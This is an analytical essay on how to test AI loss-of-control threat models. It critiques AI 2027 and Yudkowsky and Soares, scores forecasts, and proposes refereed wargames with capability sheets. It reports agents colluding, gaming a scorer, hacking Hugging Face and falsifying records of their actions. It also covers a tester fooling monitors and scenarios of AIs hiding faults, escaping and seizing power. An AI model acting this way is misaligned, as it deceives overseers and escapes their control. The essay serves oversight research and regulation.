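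Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, later conceded the point in comments that appear in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a new scenario by Steven Veld. Kokotajlo calls it a flaw that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" and thinks it would probably find some way to resist. In Veld's version, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal its weights, as the reader had suggested. It allies itself with China's leading AI and spreads to a dozen or more countries, but estimates its chance of taking over at only 10 per cent. It settles for a deal that gives the misaligned AI systems three quarters of outer space and leaves people the Earth and the rest.

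Veld's changes, which he lists at the start, look more like corrections than ad hoc fixes. OpenBrain now has two American rivals only a month behind, and Agent-4 fights back. Veld also makes alignment slightly easier, the American government more competent and the AI systems more persuasive, so both sides gain something. The closer race has independent support, because the leading American companies turned out to be closer together than *AI 2027* assumed. But Veld does not say how much each change alters the chance of takeover. The original slowdown ending also still stands, and readers who start there will not learn that Kokotajlo no longer finds Agent-4's behaviour realistic.

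Kokotajlo also cites the games in favour of Veld's scenario. He thought its international treaty came too fast and was too optimistic, but he takes it seriously because similar things often happen in the project's exercises. This is a better use of the evidence, because governments do sign treaties and players can imagine being officials much more easily than being Agent-4. The facilitators' rulings could still have produced the pattern.

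### Scoring the forecast

The AI Futures Project has returned to its predictions several times. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. A simple average over the individual predictions would have given 75 per cent and made the forecast look more accurate. The graders preferred the lower figure because almost half of the predictions concerned computing power, which they considered less important than what the models could do.

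One of the largest misses was the forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software skills. In the scenario, the best score rises from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The actual best score rose only 2.5 points, to 74.5 per cent, about a fifth of the predicted gain. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.

One correction made the forecast look better. The project had published a graph forecasting the length of coding tasks AI systems could complete, but the curve did not match the project's own model. Actual progress ran at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve and 1.04 times the pace of the corrected one. The correction had independent support, since an outsider had pointed out the mismatch and anyone could compare the curve with the model. The graders reported both figures.

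The meaning of the title *AI 2027* is harder to settle. In November 2025 the project added a note that 2027 had been its single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that its medians, the dates by which it gave even odds of arrival, had been somewhat later. Lifland's median for an AI that could replace the best programmers was 2030. A forecaster can think 2027 more likely than any other year and still have a later median. But *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post from January 2026, admits that the old medians were not very prominent. The explanation fits the earlier record, although a reader who saw only the title could reasonably have taken it for a firmer prediction.

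The team has also moved its forecasts in both directions, which one would not expect if it were only postponing a failed date. In July 2025 it moved its median for a superhuman coder a year and a half later. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo then moved his median for automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In its latest revision, from summer 2026, the AI Futures Project puts the pace of progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's. It also removed some older predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had gone badly. The project discloses this, and dropping old items may be sensible, but readers need a score calculated the old way to see how much of the improvement is real.

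Its biggest error was about how much the public would care about AI. The survey the team had chosen as a measure showed no progress. The team wondered whether it should have picked a different one, because AI does seem to matter more to people than it did a year earlier. But switching at that point would have been an ad hoc fix, so the team kept the old measure and reported the miss.

The team also decided to assume in its forecasts that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Earlier forecasts were unclear about this, so the new ones are easier to understand. They are also harder to refute, since anyone can blame regulation if the predicted AI arrives late. To keep the forecasts testable, the team would have to say in advance which laws or agreements would count as a slowdown and how long a delay each would cause.

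Even a perfect score so far would be weak evidence about takeover, because the graded predictions mostly concern computing power, revenue and the abilities of AI models. A story with equally fast progress but a loyal Agent-4 would have scored nearly the same. The most relevant result may be that the team found no sign of China merging its AI companies' research, which the scenario has happening in mid-2026. Pressure from China is the main reason the committee votes to carry on in the race ending, so that step now needs more support. The narrow gap between American companies could create similar pressure, as it does in Veld's version.

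### An argument with a story attached

Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer a schedule that anyone could grade. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rests on a chain of general claims, which critics and defenders of the book describe in much the same way:

1. Training with anything like today's methods gives an AI system preferences that its developers did not choose and cannot predict.
2. AI systems eventually become more capable than humanity.
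3. Before that point, a system is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction. After it, any attempt to kill everyone would succeed.
4. Developers therefore have to get the system's preferences right before they can test them under the conditions that matter.
5. They fail, and the system kills everyone as a side effect of pursuing its own aims.

S.K., an online commenter who defends the book, says the Sable story takes up chapters 7 to 9 and describes how a superintelligence might defeat humanity. S.K. adds that the superintelligence could equally choose another strategy, such as the one in the race ending of *AI 2027*. The story is therefore an illustration, and its writers need to be right about the ending but not about how it comes about.

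If the third claim is right, people can prevent a takeover only before the dangerous point, and the book's last chapters call for international agreement to stop anyone from reaching it. After that point, people would lose however well they responded. This is like a wargame whose rules fix the result of the final battle. The rule may be correct, but a story written under it cannot be evidence for it. The story could show that takeover is possible only if each of its steps would work against people who were trying hard to prevent it, and critics would have to check those steps one at a time.

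### The charge of unfalsifiable stories

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the best-known attack on the book's method in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have a stake in whether the book is right, since they founded Mechanize, an AI company, and they note that critics expect their work to destroy the world. They complain that the book replaces evidence with parables. Its main chapter on why AI goals go wrong has a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented company, but almost no experimental results.

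Barnett and colleagues' more serious complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory fits whatever happens. Yudkowsky and Soares count a model's bad behavior as a sign of alien drives, but say its good behavior reveals little about its real aims because developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in home-made cookies plans to poison the office, which is possible but which nobody should believe without specific evidence. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models, or how easy it would be to make them act friendly, and explained both only afterwards.

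Part of this charge is fair, but good behaviour can be weak evidence. Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to be friendly or merely acting friendly, and expects a clean record 99 per cent of the time from a friendly model and 90 per cent of the time from an actor. A clean record then raises the probability that the model is friendly only from 50 to about 52 per cent. If the reader instead expects actors to keep a clean record only 20 per cent of the time, the probability rises to about 83 per cent. The dispute is therefore partly about how well a model could hide its aims, which researchers can study. The comparison with cookies also ignores the fact that people have long experience of colleagues who bring in food, and that nobody has repeatedly selected those colleagues for appearing generous.

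Mechanize's own reading of the evidence has a similar weakness. The book's online appendix describes six kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and an episode in which the chatbot Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that all six are human behaviours and therefore support a theory of "human drives" instead. But almost every vice has a human precedent, so a theory that counts all such vices as human also excludes very little. S.K. offers a better candidate for an alien drive, the fascination with spirals that some chatbots developed. Neither side had said beforehand what an alien drive would look like.

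A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues also questions whether being "alien" matters, since a superintelligent human with selfish preferences could be just as dangerous. Another argues that logic counts as evidence too, since some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and adds that when researchers provoke such behaviour in the laboratory, sceptics dismiss the setting as artificial. S.K. similarly argues that there were no takeover attempts because no model could yet survive on its own or seize power, so a model with bad aims would have had nothing to gain by trying.

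These are good reasons not to treat the present calm as proof of safety. But the complaint about prediction still stands, because if a theory applies only to future systems, nobody can find out in time that it is wrong.

The deeper disagreement is about testing. Barnett and colleagues reject the sharp line between "before" and "after". They expect AI systems to pass through a long middle stage in which they can resist control in some situations but not in others. They suggest that Microsoft is already in such a position, since nobody could easily switch it off and it could not easily take over the world. Developers would see and correct problems during this stage, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. This works if systems in the middle stage reveal their faults, but in *AI 2027* Agent-4 hides its faults throughout that stage.

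Both sides could state in advance which test results would count against their view. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the gap between how models behave when they believe they are being watched and when they believe they are not should widen as models become more capable. If several generations show no such gap, in tests that the models cannot recognise as tests, the theory should lose support. If the gap keeps growing even though developers patch each problem they find, Mechanize's confidence in gradual correction should fall. *AI 2027* is partly falsifiable because its dates and figures can prove wrong, and some have. Its account of Agent-4's goals will need a test of this kind.

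### The move nobody can name

Yudkowsky and Soares's third claim is that a superintelligence would win, and it doesn't specify how. This can be sound reasoning, though many people find it evasive. A beginner can expect to lose to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves the grandmaster will play, since anyone who could predict them all would play equally well. Similarly, if the forecast about superintelligence is right, nobody can supply the exact winning move that a critic might demand before accepting it. Refuting ten plans that people thought of shows only that people's plans fail.

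Forecasts from chess ratings are trustworthy because they rest on the results of many games, played under the same rules by opponents who start with equal pieces. Under the standard formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 per cent, and one rated 800 points above should score about 99 per cent. A forecast about a superintelligence has no such record behind it, and the AI may also start from a very weak position, as in the Washington game. In chess, a large advantage in skill can make up for some missing pieces, but nobody has measured how large a material disadvantage it could overcome in a struggle over the world's computers and power stations.

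Without such limits, the argument that the AI "would find a way" can rescue any story. If the human team cuts the network connection or switches off the data centres, the AI finds another way to get out or keep running. The control staff of Unified Vision 2001 reasoned like this when they ruled that future sensors would find all 21 hidden missiles. When used after a bad result, the argument fails most of the tests for a correction. No evidence from outside the story supports it, it fits any result, and the author seldom lets the human side use it, even though people may have capable AI systems of their own.

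The AI Futures Project mostly resisted the temptation to claim that the AI would "find a way to victory" without saying how. Its writers say that from October 2027 onwards they are guessing the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans in most fields, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. But they thought that leaving out the details would lose much of the project's value. Describing specific moves gave critics something to challenge, which led to the objection about Agent-4's surrender.

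An author can rely on unnamed moves honestly by stating them as a premise. The author should specify what the system can do, what resources it has left and what its opponents are doing. For example, an author might claim that if every listed route to regaining power fails, an AI system running on a hundred rented computers while governments search for it still has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding by a route that nobody has listed.

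Suppose that the listed routes together have a 10 per cent chance of working, and that if they all fail, there is a 20 per cent chance that an unnamed route works. The total chance is 0.10 + (0.90 × 0.20), or 28 per cent. If a critic shows that the listed routes have only a 5 per cent chance, the total falls to 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.20), or 24 per cent. An author who still says 28 per cent has implicitly raised the chance of an unnamed route from 20 per cent to just over 24.

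That chance may change for good reasons. If the listed routes all fail because the system cannot get enough electricity, the same shortage would probably block many unlisted ones, and the figure should fall. If, in trials, the system keeps finding methods its testers had not foreseen, the figure should rise. Testers could collect this evidence by listing every way they can think of to escape a sealed test network, letting a model try, and counting how often it escapes by a method not on the list. The result would apply only to that model and that network, but it would be a much better starting point than an analogy with chess.

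### The move nobody has thought of

The opposite mistake is to treat a move as impossible because no person has suggested it. A writer makes this mistake in a reassuring scenario by listing escape routes, blocking each one and declaring the system contained. The reply that cited the games came close to the same mistake. Kokotajlo writes that, before reading Veld's scenario, he had not carefully considered what would happen if two misaligned AI systems thought about cooperating after one country stole the other's model. Veld, a new writer, raised this important possibility after Kokotajlo had already helped to write *AI 2027* and run many exercises.

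Organisers can estimate roughly how incomplete a list is with a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose two teams, working separately, each list 20 ways a copy of an AI system might survive a shutdown, and 12 appear on both lists, making 28 different routes in all. If the teams found routes independently, and all routes were equally easy to find, the total would be about 20 × 20 / 12, or 33, so about five are missing. The real number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to think of the same obvious routes. The method also cannot count routes that only a more capable system would find. The estimate is therefore a rough minimum, but it is enough to show that the teams' finished list is incomplete.

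The same caution applies to ways of keeping control. Lifland told AXRP that the team spent some time trying to write a slowdown ending that turned out well even if a pause of two or three months was too short. They found none that seemed realistic, mainly because of what governments would have to do. This is some evidence that such an outcome would be difficult, but a few writers' failure to imagine a good path does not rule one out, just as their players' failure to think of a hidden way back in does not make Agent-4 safe.

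In July 2026, the same group published a plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes its main measures as slower research, more openness from AI companies and a wider spread of power among companies and countries. The plan is a proposal, not a forecast that governments will adopt it, and the group is now promoting a policy as well as defending its predictions. But the plan gives players on the human side a strategy that is missing from both endings of *AI 2027*.

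## How could a loss-of-control threat model be put to such a test?

The procedure below is an untested proposal built from established practice in wargaming and AI evaluation. It combines an AI player who can act freely, human players who are trying to win and a full record of the rulings, which no published AI takeover exercise has done. Whoever wrote the threat model first restates it as numbered steps, each of which could fail. The organisers then decide what the AI can do and run a series of games under different assumptions, with separate people as players, referees and analysts. The test ends with a published verdict, along with the views of anyone who disagrees with it.

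### Steps that can fail

Weuve and colleagues say that a wargame needs "gameable" objectives, meaning ones that a game can realistically address. "AI could take over the world" is far too broad. A narrower claim might be that, at an invented company that uses thousands of AI agents in its own research, a group of these agents could keep running without permission for 30 days after the first warning, despite the company's efforts to stop them. That would be at most a Bounded loss of control.

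The author next lists what each step requires. Stix and colleagues suggest looking at an AI system's deployment context (its task and setting), its affordances (the tools and resources available to it) and its permissions, which all concern the system's surroundings. For the system itself, the author could start with the eight properties in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), which include strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Finally, the author writes down a result that would count against each step.

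| Step | What it needs | What would count against it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agents on separate tasks begin working together without permission | A shared tool and a reason to cooperate | Agents in realistic tests keep to their own tasks | Experiments and past incidents |
| 2. Some agents keep running after their tasks end | Permission to start new jobs | The company's systems stop every job that has no owner | Technical test |
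| 3. Staff leave the agents on after the first warning | An ambiguous warning and pressure to keep working | Most human teams switch the agents off in the first turn | Game |
| 4. The group gets a copy running outside the company | Access to the model, a way out and computing power | A harmless stand-in cannot leave the network | Technical test |
| 5. The group survives until day 30 | Several hiding places and a slow response | Human teams stop it in at least 22 of 24 games | Game |

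A game can test only the third and fifth steps, which depend on how people respond. Each scenario in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) leads up to a "control-undermining decision", such as a chief executive relaxing safety standards under pressure or an engineer accepting vulnerable code. Decisions like these suit a game well because the scenario's author can give them to someone else to make. If an AI system persuades the chief executive in the threat model, Red's players have to persuade the person playing the chief executive.

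### A dated sheet of capabilities

The organisers also have to decide what the AI can do before play begins. Kwa (2026), of METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, gives an example. Three METR researchers spent two hours playing themselves, but with imaginary AI systems far more capable than any that existed. On tasks with a clear measure of success, the systems succeeded 50 per cent of the time when the work would take a person 200 hours, and 80 per cent of the time when it would take 40 hours. The gamemaster decided how well they did on everything else.

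The players therefore only had to decide how to use the AI's skill, not imitate it. But hiding and persuading have no clear measure of success, so under Kwa's rules the gamemaster would decide most of a takeover game. A sheet for such a game needs at least rough odds for these abilities too.

Each entry should include a date, a source and the conditions under which researchers measured the ability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists five conditions that matter: the model, the software around it, the environment, the task and the budget.

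The best starting point for such a sheet is probably METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR asked whether the models could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded they plausibly could, but only on a small scale. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

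These findings count against the fifth step for the models of early 2026. But METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months, so a game set in December should not reuse the March figures unchanged. The sheet should state both when its figures start to apply and when they expire.

### Evidence from the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, providing evidence that no laboratory had planned to collect. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how this happened. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit software flaws, and meant each to work alone. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and the agents assigned to them began looking for ways to cheat.

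On 8 July, one of the agents turned a shared store of software packages into a message board. About 1,200 eventually used it, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Some became coordinators and handed out work. Others ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but might help the group.

The agents already knew how to produce the answers they needed. They wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. They went to Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 of them were taking part in the attack, though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI did not know its agents were doing this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

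This is strong evidence for the first step of the invented threat model, since agents that were supposed to be isolated found one another and cooperated. It also makes a slow human response more believable, but it offers much less support for the later steps. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they never found the general method of cheating they were looking for. Many runs, including those of all the attack's main coordinators, ended around the start of 12 July for reasons METR does not know. METR describes no attempt by the agents to keep themselves running indefinitely.

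The sheet should mention the investigation's limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, and agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after that period. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, could not question the main model involved, and had to rely on AI agents that were often unreliable to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They did not examine how well the safeguards had worked. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' actions. The falsifications METR saw were small, but it could not rule out having missed better ones.

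Other entries will rest on weaker evidence. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of the eight properties and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which rates the strength of the evidence, not the likelihood of the event. None of the studies had high external validity, so their results may not hold outside the laboratory. The two available studies of autonomous replication had conflicting results. The models they covered date from mid-2025 or earlier. Uuk and colleagues warn that realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to run responsibly, so some gaps in the sheet may never be filled.

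The following sheet is for the invented game. The evidence is real, but the die rolls are made up.

| Ability | Evidence | Setting on a six-sided die |
|---|---|---|
| Long software tasks with a clear measure of success | In early 2026, agents completed projects that would take experts days or weeks | Succeeds on a 2 or more |
| Cooperation | In July, about 1,200 agents shared a message board | Automatic if the agents share a tool |
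| Hiding from a routine check | Company monitors caught many cases, but a tester could fool them | Escapes on a 3 or more |
| Hiding from an active investigation | In early 2026, agents could not hide a large group | Escapes on a 6 |
| Running a copy outside the company | Two older studies of replication disagree | Succeeds on a 6 |
| Seeking lasting power | METR knew of no extreme attempt outside artificial tests | Assumed, so the game cannot test it |

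### Who does what

The test has five roles, and no one should fill more than one. The author may explain what the threat model means but may not talk to the players or make rulings. The AI side and the human side both try to win, and neither works for the author or the sponsor. The referee applies the sheet. The analyst joins only after play, when the referee hands over the log.

People playing the AI can plan in private, an advantage that the sheet does not cover. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting in place of an AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But METR says that if the monitors had also read the researcher's notes, they would have caught the plan almost immediately. The best models of early 2026 had to reason in ordinary language to solve hard problems, and companies could read that reasoning.

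A game can copy this weakness by making Red's players write their plans in a notebook. Before each turn, the referee rolls a die, and on a 1 or a 2 Blue's players see a page chosen at random. The referee leaves out this rule when the game models an AI whose reasoning nobody can read.

### Changing the assumptions

Organisers cannot vary everything, so they should choose the few assumptions that seem most likely to change the ending. The invented test varies three: whether Blue can see pages from the notebook, whether Red needs a 6 to escape an active investigation or can also escape on a 5, and whether the company's security staff can work without help from the agents. Two settings for each assumption make eight combinations. Playing each combination three times takes 24 games, and every setting appears in 12 of them.

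The organisers should also slip in some extra games with harmless agents and a false alarm, to keep Blue's players guessing.

### Four verdicts

The author and the organisers agree before play on what each verdict would mean.

- **Survives:** the AI side reaches the stated outcome often enough, against people trying to stop it, without any ad hoc fix.
- **Survives at a stated cost:** the AI side reaches it only after the author adds a requirement or narrows the claim, and the author publishes a lower probability to match.
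- **Fails:** a result that the author named in advance as counting against the threat model occurs, and no revision passes the tests for a correction.
- **Cannot be tested by a game:** the outcome depends mainly on an entry in the capability sheet.

A verdict of "survives" does not mean the threat model is likely, because the sheet may have given the AI too many advantages. Even if the AI side loses all 24 games and the verdict is "fails", it might still win up to about 12 per cent of a much longer series, and a different threat model might do better. The fourth verdict should be common, and the author should follow it with laboratory work instead of another game.

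The same procedure applies to a reassuring claim. If the company says that its staff would always stop such a group within a week, one clean win for the AI side under the agreed rules refutes the claim.

Each side, along with the referee and the author, may add a page of dissent, which the organisers print next to the verdict.

### A turn and an override

The invented game has six turns of five days each. Three players form Blue and play the company's chief executive, head of research and head of security. Two others form Red. When play begins, a small group of agents is already running without permission.

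White opens by warning that the company used more computing power last night than anyone can explain. The head of security wants to switch off all the agents. The head of research objects that this would ruin a month-long experiment, so the chief executive compromises, and Blue submits a written order assigning one engineer to investigate for an afternoon. Red's players, who have not seen the order, tell the group to hide among ordinary jobs and to look for computing power elsewhere. Blue gets no page from the notebook this turn.

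The referee treats Blue's order as an active investigation, which the group escapes only on a die roll of 6. The roll is a 5, so the engineer finds the group.

The author then asks the referee to rule that the agents had already hidden a second group somewhere else. The referee refuses, because Red never ordered this and could make the same claim to cancel any search. The author also argues that the sheet's entry for an active investigation doesn't fit this search. The entry comes from METR's judgement about a company that is seriously looking, and one engineer's afternoon is much less than that. The referee agrees and writes the following entry in the ruling log.

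| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original result | The engineer finds the group |
| Ruling | A partial search has middle odds, and the group escapes on a 4 or more, so it stays hidden |
| Reason | Blue's order, written before the roll, assigned one engineer for one afternoon |
| Made by | The referee, at the author's request, after the roll |
| Side favoured | The AI |
| Same rule for the other side? | Yes, a half-hearted search by Red for Blue's monitors also gets middle odds |
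| New claim to check | One engineer with an afternoon should miss about half of a set of harmless planted jobs |
| Cost | The story now needs a company that answers its first warning with a partial search |

The change came after the result, which is a reason for suspicion, but it meets the other criteria for a correction. Even with the change, the scenario still fails. In the second turn an outside supplier complains about strange requests, and Blue responds by assigning its whole security staff and switching off every agent. Red tries to get a copy running elsewhere but rolls a 2, and the group is gone by day ten.

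### When the overrides all lean one way

The group lasted 30 days in three of the 24 games. The human teams stopped it in the other 21, one short of the 22 that the author had said would count against the fifth step, so the threat model seems to have narrowly survived the test.

The analyst then reads the log. The referees made seven overrides across the 24 games, and six of them favoured the AI side. If each override had been equally likely to favour either side, there would be 2^7 = 128 equally likely sequences. In seven of these, exactly one override favours the humans, and in one, none does. The chance of six or more favouring the AI is therefore

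(7 + 1) / 128 = 6.25 per cent

or about 6 per cent. Had the analyst been looking for a tilt in either direction, the figure would be twice as high.

This result justifies a closer look but does not prove bias. If the capability sheet had underrated the AI, honest corrections would mostly help the AI side, and the remedy would be a better sheet. The check can also miss a biased referee. A referee whose overrides favoured the AI three times in four would produce six or more out of seven only about 44 per cent of the time. The check is weaker with fewer overrides, since even four out of four would happen by luck 6 per cent of the time. Twelve or more out of fourteen would happen by luck less than 1 per cent of the time.

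The count also gives every override equal weight. Even if the log is split four to three, a single ruling could have decided the whole series. The analyst should therefore work out how each game would have ended if the original results had stood. In the invented series, two of the AI side's three wins depended on overrides. Without those overrides, the human teams would have won 23 of the 24 games, and the threat model would have failed.

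A second referee should rule on the seven cases using descriptions that omit the first ruling and the ending. If the second referee agrees about partial searches but rejects most of the other overrides, the organisers can add the rule about searches to the rulebook and drop the rest. They should then play again, since players might have chosen differently under the new rules.

### A revision and its price

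The author notes that all three AI wins came from the 12 games in which the company's security staff could not work without the agents. That makes sense, because those teams could not switch the agents off without losing their ability to see what was happening. But even if this dependence made no difference, all three wins would fall in the same half of the series about 22 per cent of the time. The author should therefore treat the pattern as a hypothesis to test rather than a result.

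The author therefore narrows the claim to companies with this dependence and states in advance that it would count against the claim if humans won at least 11 of 12 new games. New players use the revised rulebook, and the referee makes no overrides. The group lasts 30 days in four of the 12 games.

The verdict is "survives at a stated cost". Before the test, the author had given the fifth step a 50 per cent chance at a typical AI company. If one company in five depends on its agents in this way, and the step never works at the others, the chance is at most 20 per cent. The author might reasonably argue that more companies will soon rely on agents for security, and a survey could check this. The test also gives the company in the story a reason to keep some security tools that work without the agents.

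The verdict covers only the third and fifth steps. The July incident supports the first, the second needs a technical test, and the fourth depends on a die roll that nobody can yet justify. The published verdict should judge each step separately, or readers may assume the games tested all five.

### Cost, experts and secrets

The 36 scored games, at two hours each with eight people, would take 576 person-hours, or about 14 working weeks for one person, not counting preparation and analysis. That is a lot for a small research group but very little for a company that trains AI models. For comparison, METR used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits in the six days of its July investigation. An author with less money could test a single step, such as the response to the first warning, in one short turn. Kwa's turns took 15 minutes each.

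A shortage of experts is harder to fix. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before the EU was due to gain powers to enforce its AI rules. But most people in a game don't need to know how AI models work. The best person to play a head of security, for example, is someone who has been one. Specialists are most valuable for the capability sheet, and many games could share one if an organisation such as METR published it and updated it every few months.

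A well-tested plan for escaping human control could also help somebody carry it out. The example avoids this by describing Red's moves only in general terms, such as hiding or looking for computing power, and using the odds on the sheet to settle the rest. This means referees cannot judge whether a particular method would work. If a game needs technical detail, the organisers can keep it in a restricted annex and publish the verdict, the log and the dissent without it.

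A sponsor could use secrecy to remove whatever is embarrassing. METR allowed OpenAI to redact non-public information, but stated at the top of its report whether the redactions affected its conclusions. A game's organisers could do the same. They should also announce the test before it begins, so that a sponsor who dislikes the result cannot pretend the test never took place.

### Opponents cleverer than the players

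The most serious objection is that people cannot imitate a superhuman mind. The capability sheet makes up for the skills players lack, but not for the plans they fail to think of. Organisers can narrow the gap by giving Red more people, several days to plan each turn, advice from AI models and even a look at some of Blue's orders. If Red still loses with these advantages, the loss is stronger evidence against the threat model.

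Human players might have been too capable to stand in for the models of early 2026. METR found the agents strong at work that is easy to check but significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating opponents. A clever human playing Red is likely to have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The players' cunning could make a threat model look stronger than it should, unless the sheet sets limits on it. Later models may not share the agents' weaknesses, so the organisers should check for newer measurements first.

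None of these methods work for an AI system that is far more capable than everyone taking part. If the threat model depends on moves that nobody can name, a game cannot test it.

### Uses in regulation, companies and audits

The procedure would fit most easily into the European Union's Code of Practice, which AI companies can follow voluntarily to meet their legal duties. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, available online from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, requires signatories to write scenarios for each major risk, including loss of control (Measure 2.2), and to model how the risk could come about (Measure 3.3). A tested threat model could serve both purposes. Although the Code lists simulations among its examples of model evaluation, a game in which people play the AI belongs with risk modelling because it does not evaluate an actual model.

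Other parts of the Code already resemble the procedure. A company has to explain why it considers a model's risks acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold (Measure 7.2). This is close to writing down, for each step, a result that would count against it. After a serious incident, or if one of those conditions arises, the company has to update its report and record what changed and why in a changelog (Measure 7.6). After the July incident, for example, a company that had relied on keeping its agents isolated would have had good reason to revisit that assumption.

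The Code also separates roles. Companies should define who is responsible for overseeing risks, owning them, monitoring them and giving assurance that the process works (Measure 8.1). In the arrangement recommended for larger companies, the executive who monitors risks cannot also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) turns this measure into a detailed checklist. In a game, the executive who owns the risk could be the sponsor, and the people responsible for assurance could choose the referee and the analyst.

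Companies now have more reason to take these duties seriously. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine companies up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, Euronews reported that the rules faced their first enforcement test over lab incidents (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). A regulator with a small staff could not run dozens of games itself, but it could ask for a ruling log and count the overrides in an afternoon.

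A company would most naturally run the game as part of its safety framework, the document that sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks. In METR's (2025) template for such frameworks, the company identifies its risks and then analyses them. The game would come between those stages, after the company has written its scenarios and before it relies on them. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that Anthropic already maps actors, attack pathways and harms when it judges whether a model is approaching a dangerous threshold. Independent players could then try to find flaws in that map.

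Outside auditors would be better placed than the company to choose the players and publish the dissent, but they depend on the company's cooperation. METR let the four companies in its pilot withdraw silently and admits that it left out some unflattering claims, partly to protect its working relationships. An auditor running a game would face the same pressure to leave things out of the game's log. A contract agreed before the game starts would help if it let the company correct facts but not remove rulings.

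Audits could also supply the capability sheet. METR tentatively planned to repeat its assessment in late 2026, which would replace the figures from February and March. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR also wants companies to log incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper, ideally independent, investigation. Each investigation could change an entry on the sheet, and any threat model that had held up in a game using the old entry would need to be tested again.
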